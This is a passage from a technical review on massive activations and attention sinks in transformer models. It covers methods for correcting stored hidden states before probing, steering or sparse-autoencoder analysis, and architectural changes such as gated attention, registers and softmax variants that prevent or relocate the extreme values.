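Excluding the first position works in GPT-2, where massive activations occur nowhere else, and in Llama with BOS. It fails in Qwen and Pythia because a few massive tokens at later positions are enough to keep PC1 dominant. If a fraction $f$ of tokens is massive, with length $M$, and ordinary tokens have length $s$, PC1's share is roughly

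$$w \approx \frac{f M^2}{f M^2 + s^2}.$$

With the lengths from the synthetic example, the share is still 71 percent if only one token in 10,000 is massive. An exclusion rule therefore has to remove nearly every massive token.

Two other measurements by Delisle and Tan fit this explanation. Tokens with very large norms made up 1.4 percent of the sample in GPT-2, 1.9 percent in Qwen and 2.9 percent in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2 these are all first tokens, so the higher figures suggest that the other two models also have massive tokens later in the text. Delisle and Tan also replaced each token's PC1 coefficient with the average for its position while the model was running. The prediction loss stayed at 2.60 in Llama, but rose from 2.58 to 4.44 in Qwen and from 3.15 to 3.29 in Pythia-1.4B. Position alone therefore doesn't determine which tokens are massive in Qwen and Pythia-1.4B.

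Excluding the first position fails for Llama run without BOS, possibly because the massive activations then spread over later tokens. Oh and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B, a BOS token can prevent a later full stop from acquiring massive activations, and Llama may behave similarly. Running the model with BOS and then dropping the BOS state from the data is safer. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out BOS removes the dominant component but also damages the model's predictions.

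In the Gemma row with BOS, dropping the first slot of each stored sequence left PC1 at 67 percent, and in texts of up to 512 tokens it changed nothing. Dropping special tokens by their identity worked much better. Padding probably explains the difference, since some software adds it to the front of short texts, which moves BOS out of the first slot.

Even a correct exclusion can leave some of the variance concentrated in PC1. In an evaluation of Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B that excluded special tokens, content error was 1.56 times total error, which implies that PC1 still held about 36 percent of the variance.

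### Filtering by norm

A norm filter keeps a hidden state only if

$$\|\mathbf{h}_i\| \le c \cdot \operatorname{median}_j \|\mathbf{h}_j\|.$$

A norm cutoff finds massive tokens at any position without a list of candidates. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm when they evaluated the Qwen Scope dictionaries on Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8 percent of tokens, so no token had a norm between 5 and 20 times the median. Removing these tokens reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from over 99 percent to below 3 percent, which is why the ratio of content error to total error dropped to almost 1. The texts were 128 tokens long, so first tokens made up 0.78 percent of all tokens, and most of the removed tokens were probably first tokens.

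At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs reduced the ratio from 4.0 to 1.09, but the cutoff of 20 removed nothing because the massive tokens there had norms between 10 and 20 times the median. This is expected if ordinary states grow with depth while massive activations stay nearly constant. An analyst should therefore set the cutoff separately for each layer, in the gap between the norms of ordinary and massive tokens, rather than reuse one number for the whole model.

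Filtering out the extreme tokens can make a reconstruction score look worse. In one layer 18 dictionary, it raised the unexplained share of total variance from 23 to 33 percent, because reconstructing PC1 no longer improved the score. The higher figure describes the ordinary tokens more accurately.

Filtering the training data has another drawback. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders without the states whose norm, after centring, exceeded ten times the median. The table shows how much content variance the autoencoders left unexplained.

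| Model | Ordinary tokens, standard training | Ordinary tokens, filtered training | All tokens, standard training | All tokens, filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 7,687% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 22.1% | 185% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 19.8% | 2,427% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | 34.3% | 32.3% | 25,329% |

On ordinary tokens, filtering helped slightly in three models and hurt in Qwen, for unclear reasons. On all tokens, every filtered autoencoder did worse than always predicting the mean. An encoder that has never received an input with a norm of 3,000 responds with huge coefficients on unrelated features. Feeding these reconstructions back into GPT-2 raised its prediction loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard autoencoder. When such an autoencoder is used in a running model, the tokens excluded from its training should bypass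 it.

### Centring and standardising

Neither exclusion nor norm filtering removes an outlier dimension, which affects every token that remains. Centring replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}$ and so removes the part that all tokens share. Standardisation also divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel tested both, using 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, then correlated the cosines between words with the ratings in every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Standardisation worked best of the methods they tried, with consistent gains everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone gave substantial gains in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions also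 vary enormously and subtracting a mean doesn't reduce that variation.

Earlier work had suggested that final layers represent word meaning poorly, but in this test, the corrected later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better. The evidence concerns outlier dimensions in models with 768 dimensions. First tokens with massive activations probably had little influence on the results, because the test averaged over hundreds of sentences.

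Subtracting a baseline from the cosine similarity is a weaker correction. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, rescale similarities so that the typical similarity to random items becomes the lower bound. They note that this does not directly address outlier dimensions. If one baseline is used for the whole space, the rescaling does not change how pairs rank by similarity.

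Massive tokens complicate centring, because they also enter the mean. In the synthetic example with 100 tokens, the massive dimensions have means of 26 and 15, although ordinary tokens have values near 0 there. Subtracting the mean then adds the same vector of length 30 to every ordinary state, whose own length is only 19.2. Two unrelated ordinary tokens had a cosine near 0 before centring and have

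$$\cos \approx \frac{30^2}{30^2 + 19.2^2} \approx 0.71$$

afterwards. So the analyst should drop the massive tokens before computing the mean.

Standardisation is more robust to this mistake. The massive token raises the standard deviation of the first massive dimension to about 259, so its value there becomes $(2{,}600 - 26)/259$, or about 10, while ordinary tokens end up at −0.1. The other 4,094 entries have a standard deviation of 1, so two massive tokens with unrelated content now have a cosine of about 0.05 instead of 0.99996. However, standardisation almost erases any information ordinary tokens hold in the two massive dimensions, since it shrinks a variation of 0.3 to 0.001. If the analyst instead computes the statistics from ordinary tokens only, the massive token's value becomes about 8,700, and the analyst has to leave that token out of the comparison.

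### Ranks instead of values

An analyst can replace each entry with its rank within the vector, which requires no statistics from other tokens. With 4,096 entries, the highest rank is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so two massive dimensions contribute at most about 0.15 percent of a rank correlation. In Timkey and van Schijndel's test, ranking improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardisation did.

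Parupudi's comparison of text encoders supports a similar choice when a few dimensions dominate. In the nine affected encoders, Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences, gave about half the gain of rank comparison. An encoder's training doesn't reliably predict whether it has dominant dimensions, so this has to be measured. E5-Mistral has them even though it was trained with a cosine objective, while multilingual BERT lacks them without such training.

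### Removing components and whitening

Massive tokens point in nearly the same direction, so removing that direction brings them close to ordinary length. If $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_D$ are the top principal components, the corrected state is

$$\mathbf{h}' = (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) - \sum_{j=1}^{D} \big(\mathbf{p}_j \cdot (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\big)\, \mathbf{p}_j.$$

Unlike exclusion, removing components keeps every token in the data. It also deletes whatever else varies along those directions, so the choice of $D$ matters. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components, using a rule of thumb of one per hundred dimensions. The method generally worked, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. In RoBERTa, removing only one component improved the match. In GPT-2's final layer, no number of components helped much, although standardisation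 did.

Removing one component is often enough to correct for massive activations. Delisle and Tan removed between 0 and 50 components from Pythia-160M's states before training autoencoders, then counted how many of the 50 most important features recurred in a second run. The share that recurred was 4 percent with no components removed, 86 percent with one, 90 percent with two, and between 74 and 84 percent with five or more. If the data have no dominant direction, removing components can only discard content, which fits the slight loss in Parupudi's unaffected encoders.

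Whitening rescales every principal component to similar variance. With $\lambda_j$ the variance along component $j$, the new coordinates are

$$y_j = \frac{\mathbf{p}_j \cdot (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}{\sqrt{\lambda_j + \epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4} \lambda_1.$$

The constant $\epsilon$, set here to the value Delisle and Tan chose, limits how much whitening magnifies directions with almost no variance. They trained autoencoders on whitened states and reversed the whitening before measuring the error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening lowered the content error by 39 percent, about as much as removing PC1 before training (38 percent). But the total error rose to 2.4 times its former value, because reversing the whitening enlarges errors along PC1 that were small in the whitened states.

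Whitening had little effect on content error in other models, lowering it by less than 2 percent in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B and raising it by 1 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The constant $\epsilon$ may explain why whitening and PC1 removal look so similar in Qwen. PC1 holds 99.9 percent of the variance there, so the average variance along the other 3,583 components is about $3 \times 10^{-7} \lambda_1$, far below $\epsilon$. The formula therefore divides most of them by about the same number and mainly shrinks PC1 a hundredfold relative to the rest.

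Saraswatula and Klindt found in 2025 that whitening improved sparse probing with autoencoder features, which may be a reason to whiten even though it made the reconstruction less accurate.

### Centring steering vectors

Some analysts build a steering vector by averaging hidden states over texts that show the target behaviour, without a contrasting class. That average contains everything the texts share with ordinary text. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan measured a cosine of 0.95 (in absolute value) between PC1 and the mean of all hidden states, so an uncentred average mostly points along the massive direction. Mean-centring subtracts the average over a general set of texts:

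$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{target}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{target}}} \mathbf{h}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_{\text{general}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{general}}} \mathbf{h}(x).$$

Suppose the target texts have 100 tokens, one of them massive as in the synthetic example, and the target behaviour contributes a vector of length 3. The uncentred average has a massive part of length 30, so its cosine with the behaviour's direction is only 0.1. Subtracting the average of general texts that also have 100 tokens removes the massive part. If the general texts have 90 tokens, a massive part of length 3.3 remains, which is more than the behaviour contributes. Centring therefore works best after removing the massive tokens, or when the general texts are the same length as the target texts.

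In Gemma, Ye and colleagues doubled the success rate by subtracting contrasting prompts, which supports removing the part that hidden states share, even at a single token. A difference of means between two classes needs no separate centring, because subtracting the same mean from both classes leaves the difference unchanged.

### Whether the removed directions carry information

Rudman and colleagues argued in 2023 that outlier dimensions carry task information, so removing them might discard what the analyst is looking for. The evidence from pretrained models is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence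 on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, where zeroing an outlier dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. The values in these dimensions also depended strongly on whether the token was a full stop or in first position, so they carry some information.

Removing PC1 appears to cause negligible loss in text classification. The probes that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen's hidden states did as well without it, and in the other seven models they tested, average accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

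Removing PC1 loses more information about other properties. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear regression on the full hidden states explained 95 percent of the variation in a token's log position, compared with 74 percent without PC1. For surprisal, which measures how improbable the next token was under the model, the figure fell from 55 to 19 percent. PC1 probably helps predict surprisal because it marks BOS, and the token after BOS is hard to predict. PC1 and the norm of the hidden state each explained 32 percent of the variation in surprisal. An analyst who needs this information can store the norm or the PC1 coefficient separately before removing PC1 from the vectors.

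These results leave the question open for fine-tuned models, because training could encode the answer to a task in any dimension, including one with a large variance. The safest reply to the objection is to run the analysis with and without the correction. If a probe's accuracy drops only when a particular dimension is removed, and the classes are matched for length and position, that dimension carries information about the task.

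### Moving a corrected direction back into the model

A steering vector has to act on the running model's uncorrected hidden states, so the analyst must convert a direction found in corrected data. With standardised data, reading and steering need opposite conversions. A probe with weights $w_i$ on standardised entries has weights $w_i/\sigma_i$ on raw ones, whereas a shift of $\Delta z_i$ in standardised units corresponds to

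$$\Delta h_i = \sigma_i\, \Delta z_i.$$

In the synthetic example, a chance difference of 0.1 in the first massive dimension becomes a shift of 26 in raw units, more than the length of an ordinary token's hidden state. The conversion restores the component that standardisation had suppressed. Setting the steering vector's massive dimensions to zero prevents this without changing the model's own massive activations.

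Deleting the first principal component (PC1) from the running model is much riskier than removing it from stored hidden states. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the output of one early feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9. Restoring the original PC1 coefficient at layer 16 lowered the loss only to 10.8, because the damage had already occurred in the layers in between.

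### A diagnostic procedure

The steps below use the earlier example of a direction that measures text length. The positive texts have 50 tokens, the negative texts have 100, and each text contains one massive token.

1. Plot the norms by position, separately for each layer. Here the first token has a norm of 3,002 and the others about 19, a ratio of 156, so any cutoff between 5 and 100 times the median separates them. In real data, the plot would also reveal massive delimiters.

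2. List the largest entries of the suspect tokens. Two dimensions stand out, and all other entries are below about 1.5 in magnitude. Then check the same dimensions at ordinary tokens. If the values are large there too, they are outlier dimensions, and dropping tokens won't remove them.

3. Compute PC1's share with and without the suspect tokens. It is 99.7 percent with them and well under 1 percent without them. If it had stayed high, as in Qwen-2.5-7B without the first position, some massive tokens would still be in the data.

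4. Match positions and lengths between the classes. With the massive token included, the difference of means has a cosine of only 0.1 with the content difference. Dropping that token from every text removes the massive part. Cutting the negative texts to 50 tokens also works, because the massive part is then equal in both classes and cancels.

5. Report the result with and without the correction, on test data in which length is unrelated to class. On texts with the original lengths, both directions separate the classes almost perfectly. If every test text instead has a random length between 50 and 100 tokens, the uncorrected direction's AUROC falls to about 0.51, while the corrected direction's stays close to 1.

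## Changes to the model that prevent or relocate the extreme values

Correcting stored hidden states does not change the running model, so massive activations still affect steering and the rest of the model's computation. Researchers have therefore also changed models so that extreme values either do not form or form in a token that an analyst can ignore. Most of these changes work only if they are in place during training. They can remove attention sinks, remove massive activations or make interpretability tools work better, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

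### Extra terms in the softmax

A head needs an attention sink because its softmax weights must sum to one. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed relaxing this constraint by adding one to the denominator. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ under the query of token $i$, the weights become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one. If 100 keys all score −10, their total weight is 0.0045 and the head adds almost nothing. An ordinary softmax would give each key a weight of 0.01, for a total of 1.

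Adding one to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding a key that scores 0 for every query and has a value vector of zeros. Because this score is fixed, a head can switch off only by giving all the real keys very negative scores, and these scores must be lower for longer texts. If every real key scores −5, 100 keys together still get 40 percent of the attention weight, and 4,096 keys get 97 percent.

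A learned number $b$ for each head makes this easier:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

With $b = 8$, 100 keys that score 0 get only 3 percent of the weight in total. OpenAI used this version in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The change amounts to multiplying the ordinary attention output by

$$\frac{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_m e^{s_{im}} - b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

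This factor is close to 0 when no key has a high score. If one of the 100 keys scores 12, the factor rises from 0.03 to 0.98.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave each head a learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and a learned value $\mathbf{v}'$ that belong to no token:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} \mathbf{v}_j + e^{s_i'} \mathbf{v}'}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_i'}}, \qquad s_i' = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

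The output is close to zero when $\mathbf{v}'$ has a small norm and the query scores highly against $\mathbf{k}'$. Here the extra score depends on the query, and $\mathbf{v}'$ can supply the small constant that a sink token would otherwise add.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models trained on about 2 billion tokens: a standard model, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with extra learned keys and values in its attention layers. All three predicted text equally well. (The paper gives each a perplexity of 3.04, but this is probably the loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21.) Massive activations disappeared only in the model with the extra keys and values, where the largest entries instead grew gradually with depth. Most of this model's attention went to the extra keys, even in the first layer, so the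 sink had moved from the text's tokens to those keys.

Three other changes did not prevent massive activations in GPT-2: Miller's softmax, a learned component added to every query and key, and a learned constant added to each head's output. The constant's failure suggests that a head needs a way to turn off its other output, not only a bias. The failure of Miller's softmax is harder to interpret because it differs from the successful change in both the key and the value. Training a model with a learned key and a value fixed at zero would show which of the two matters. The gpt-oss design lies between these cases, with a learned score that is the same for every query and no value vector, so the GPT-2 results do not settle whether it prevents massive activations.

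### Gated attention

A gate controls a head's output directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared some 30 variants and got the best results from

$$\mathbf{o}_i' = \sigma(W_\theta \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i) \odot \mathbf{o}_i,$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i$ is the normalised hidden state of the token that is attending. The attention weights still sum to one, but if the input to $\sigma$ is −5, only 0.7 percent of the output passes. A model can have one gate for each entry of a head's output or a single gate for the whole head.

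The table shows results for mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, after training on 400 billion tokens. Except where noted, there is one gate per entry.

| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79% |
| 48 query heads instead of 32, no gate | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45% |
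| Gate on each head's output | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82% |
| Gate on each head's output, one per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05% |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17% |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74% |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18% |
| Gate on the combined output of all heads | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41% |

One gate per head achieves most of the gain with only 1.6 million extra parameters, so added capacity can't explain the gain. The gate's position matters for reasons that follow from the formulas. Gates on queries or keys change the scores, but the head must still output a full weighted average of the values. A gate on the heads' combined output can't turn off one head and leave another on. A gate on the values depends on the token that receives attention, so it can't close for one query and open for another.

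With the gate on the head outputs, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent on average across layers, and from 83 to 4 percent in layer 21. Qiu and colleagues also trained dense models with 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, narrowing the feed-forward blocks to offset the parameters added by the gates. The gated model had no attention sink, and its perplexity was 6.130, compared with 6.180 without the gate.

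Better predictions do not by themselves show that sinks were harmful. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the gate's nonlinearity. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices combine into a single low-rank linear map, which the gate makes more flexible. They also credit the gates' sparsity, meaning that most gate values are close to zero. Gates also made training more stable. A 48-layer model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008 without gates but trained successfully with them.

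In 2026, Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested which property of the gate removes the sinks. They used the 7-billion-parameter setup from their other experiments and varied the information available to the gate.

| Gate depends on | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink score | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Hidden state | one per entry | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
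| Hidden state | one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Hidden state | one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | one per entry | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | one per token | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position | not specified | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | not specified | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

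Giving each head its own gate that depends on the hidden state nearly eliminates sinks, with almost no increase in perplexity. Constant gates halve the largest activation but leave most of the sinks in place. This difference is strong evidence that sinks substitute for a gate that responds to the text. When all heads shared one gate per token, the largest activation fell twelvefold but two thirds of the sinks remained, so massive activations can shrink much more than sinks do.

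The paper describes the massive activations as effectively eliminated, but values of 202 and 186 remain, both above the threshold of 100. Whether they count as massive also depends on the median, which the comparison does not include. They could still distort an analysis. If the massive entries in the synthetic example are scaled down in proportion until the larger one is 202, the averages of two unrelated 100-token texts have a cosine of 0.60. That is much lower than the original 0.996, but the content alone would give a value near 0.

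Gates also change how to read an attention map. A head with a closed gate may put high weights on relevant tokens and still add nothing to the residual stream, so an analyst should consider the gate values along with the weights.

### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each one as a token. In two such models, CLIP ViT-L and DINOv2 ViT-L, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations at patches whose positions varied from image to image, so dropping a fixed position would not remove them. Darcet and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023. They added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the sequence for every image:

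$$X = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}}, \mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n, \mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_m].$$

The vectors $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ represent the patches, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}}$ represents the whole image, and $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_m$ are the registers, which other tokens can attend to. Models trained with registers had smoother attention maps and did better on later tasks.

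Registers relocate both massive activations and attention sinks. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations in one of the four registers and in none of the patches. That register also received most of the class token's attention in the last layer.

To test Darcet and colleagues' suggestion that registers collect information about the whole image, Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced every register state in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in all four model sizes. In image classification, registers therefore act mainly as constants, like massive tokens in language models.

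Registers normally require training a new model, but in 2025 Jiang and colleagues added one to a model that was already trained. They identified the neurons that produce the patches with extreme values and moved those neurons' output into the added register when running the model.

Delisle and Tan tested both kinds of register by training sparse autoencoders on patch states from a middle layer of DINOv2-base and measuring how many features recurred between training runs.

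| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Register added later, 2 neurons moved | 75.7% | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Register added later, 50 neurons moved | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

Registers nearly eliminate the dominance of the first principal component (PC1), which stops the usual reconstruction score from being misleading. Total unexplained variance rises only because an almost perfect reconstruction of PC1 no longer hides the error in the other components. Moving the output of just two neurons is not enough to produce this effect.

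The autoencoders did not clearly improve with registers. They left a larger share of the content unexplained, although the figures are not fully comparable because each refers to the variance outside a different PC1. Fewer features had a match in another run that reached the similarity threshold of 0.7, but the median cosine of the best match rose from 0.40 to between 0.47 and 0.48. Some matches without registers may have come from a shared component along PC1. Removing PC1 before training, without adding registers, also lowered the share of features with a match, to 16.6 percent. These rates cover all features, so they don't show whether the most important ones became more reproducible.

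In a language model, a BOS token can play a similar role when the extreme values are confined to it. Its hidden state is even more constant than a register's, because a register can attend to the image.

### A change to the optimiser

Massive activations lie in single coordinates, possibly because Adam rescales the update of each weight separately. Kaul and colleagues proposed OrthoAdam in 2024 to remove this preference. It rotates the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ with a fixed orthogonal matrix $Q$, applies Adam's rescaling, and rotates the result back:

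$$\Delta\mathbf{w} \propto -Q^\top \mathrm{Adam}(Q\mathbf{g}).$$

For example, Adam's first step for the gradient (10, 0.1) has the same size in both coordinates, because the rescaling leaves only the signs. If $Q$ rotates by 45 degrees, the step is entirely in the first coordinate. The direction of an Adam update therefore depends on the choice of axes, and with a random rotation the model's own coordinates are no longer special.

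Training could remove large entries without shortening the hidden states. Suppose it spread a massive token's length of 3,002 evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Each entry would have a magnitude of about 47, well below the threshold for a massive activation. But the token would distort cosine similarity, principal components and differences of means exactly as before, because these depend on lengths and angles rather than on the axes. Judging whether a new optimiser helps an analyst therefore requires measuring the lengths of the hidden states as well as their largest entries.

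### A loss that separates tokens from BOS

Anand and colleagues changed the fine-tuning of their speech recognition system. They found that the sinks at later positions, unlike the one at BOS, emerged during fine-tuning. These sinks occurred at tokens with little meaning that appear in every training example, such as the markers around the audio and video. To prevent them, the researchers added a decorrelation loss that penalises similarity to the BOS state:

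$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decorr}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\, i}\; \cos^2\!\left(\mathbf{h}_{i}^{(\ell)}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell)}\right).$$

The mean covers every token $i$ after BOS and every layer $\ell$ except the first and the last. The BOS state points almost entirely along the massive dimensions, so the penalty mostly affects each state's components in those dimensions.

The loss removed the sinks and massive activations at the later positions, but it does not target the sink at BOS. The table shows word error rates (lower is better). The compression factor is the number of neighbouring audio or video vectors that the system averages into one token.

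| Input | Compression | Standard training | With decorrelation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 4 | 2.62% | 2.61% |
| Audio | 16 | 4.83% | 3.91% |
| Audio | 32 | 12.92% | 11.50% |
| Video | 1 | 25.84% | 25.63% |
| Video | 5 | 45.19% | 34.08% |
| Audio and video | 4 and 2 | 2.44% | 2.42% |
| Audio and video | 16 and 5 | 4.15% | 3.72% |

The benefit appears mainly at high compression, where few informative tokens remain. Anand and colleagues conclude that the extra sinks divert attention from these tokens. This is plausible, but the loss also acts on ordinary tokens and could help in other ways. They tried three strengths for the loss and chose one by its error rate, which may slightly exaggerate the gains, though hardly enough to explain an improvement of 11 points. An existing method that redistributes attention while the model runs lowered the error rate for the most compressed audio only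 to 12.81 percent and left the massive activations in place.

### Masking dimensions of the first token

Shi and colleagues intervened in a finished model. Their method, WeMask, starts at the layer where massive activations emerge and sets selected entries of the first token's input to each later attention block to zero:

$$\mathbf{h}_0 \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_0 \odot (1 - \mathbf{m}).$$

The mask $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 in the dimensions where RMSNorm has its largest learned scales and 0 elsewhere. The aim is to make the first token's key less rigid. The equation changes only the input to attention, so the massive activations should remain in the residual stream and still cause problems for analysts who store hidden states.

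In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10 percent of the dimensions raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9 percent without further training. Fine-tuning with the mask gave the same average. Some gains on other tests were larger. For example, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 20.3 to 22.1 percent with 70 percent of the dimensions masked. The sinks weakened but did not disappear. Masking random dimensions or those with the largest activations clearly lowered performance.

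Masking all dimensions reduced average accuracy to 37.9 percent. If the projections have no bias terms, the full mask gives the first token a key and a value of zero, so attention from later tokens uses Miller's softmax in the affected layers. A model trained with ordinary sinks can't simply switch to this softmax, because its queries depend on the sink's high score. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the full mask, accuracy recovered to 62.2 percent, about two points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

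Some researchers conclude that weakening sinks is better than eliminating them. This may apply only to models that learned to use sinks, since models trained with gating from the start had almost no sinks and predicted text just as well.

### Adoption in released models

Some widely used open models now include these changes. The gpt-oss models have a learned softmax term, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses gated attention. DINOv2's developers also released versions with registers.

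A design that reduces massive activations in one experiment may not do so in a released model. Sandwich normalisation reduced the largest activation sevenfold in the 7-billion-parameter test, yet the Gemma 3 models, which also normalise each block's output, have some of the largest recorded values. Measuring the lengths of a model's hidden states is therefore more reliable than inferring them from its architecture.

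### Tests with interpretability tools

Most experiments on these changes measured prediction, attention or the size of activations. Few tested whether probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders work better.

| Change | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added to the softmax denominator | Not reported in the GPT-2 test | Remain in GPT-2 | Not tested |
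| Learned key and value | Move to the added key | Gone in GPT-2 | Not tested |
| Gates that depend on the hidden state, separate for each head | Nearly gone | Much smaller | Next-token probes train more easily |
| Registers | Move to a register | Move to a register | Autoencoder scores become accurate, but features do not clearly improve |
| Decorrelation loss | Gone at later positions | Gone at later positions | Not tested |
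| Masking the first token's attention input | Weaker | Probably remain | Not tested |

The evidence for gates is Kim and colleagues' probe experiment, in which the gated model's advantage largely disappeared once the probes converged.

Gates might also make steering more even across positions. In the scaled-down example with a largest entry of 202, the massive token has a length of about 234, so a steering vector of length 20 turns it by 5 degrees instead of 0.4. But steering can also change the gates, because they depend on the hidden state. If a steering vector raises a gate's input from −5 to −1, the gate lets through 27 percent of the head's output instead of 0.7 percent, and a head that was writing almost nothing to the residual stream begins to affect it. An experiment could apply the same steering vector to matched models with and without gates and record the gate values, which would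 show whether the more even response outweighs this side effect.
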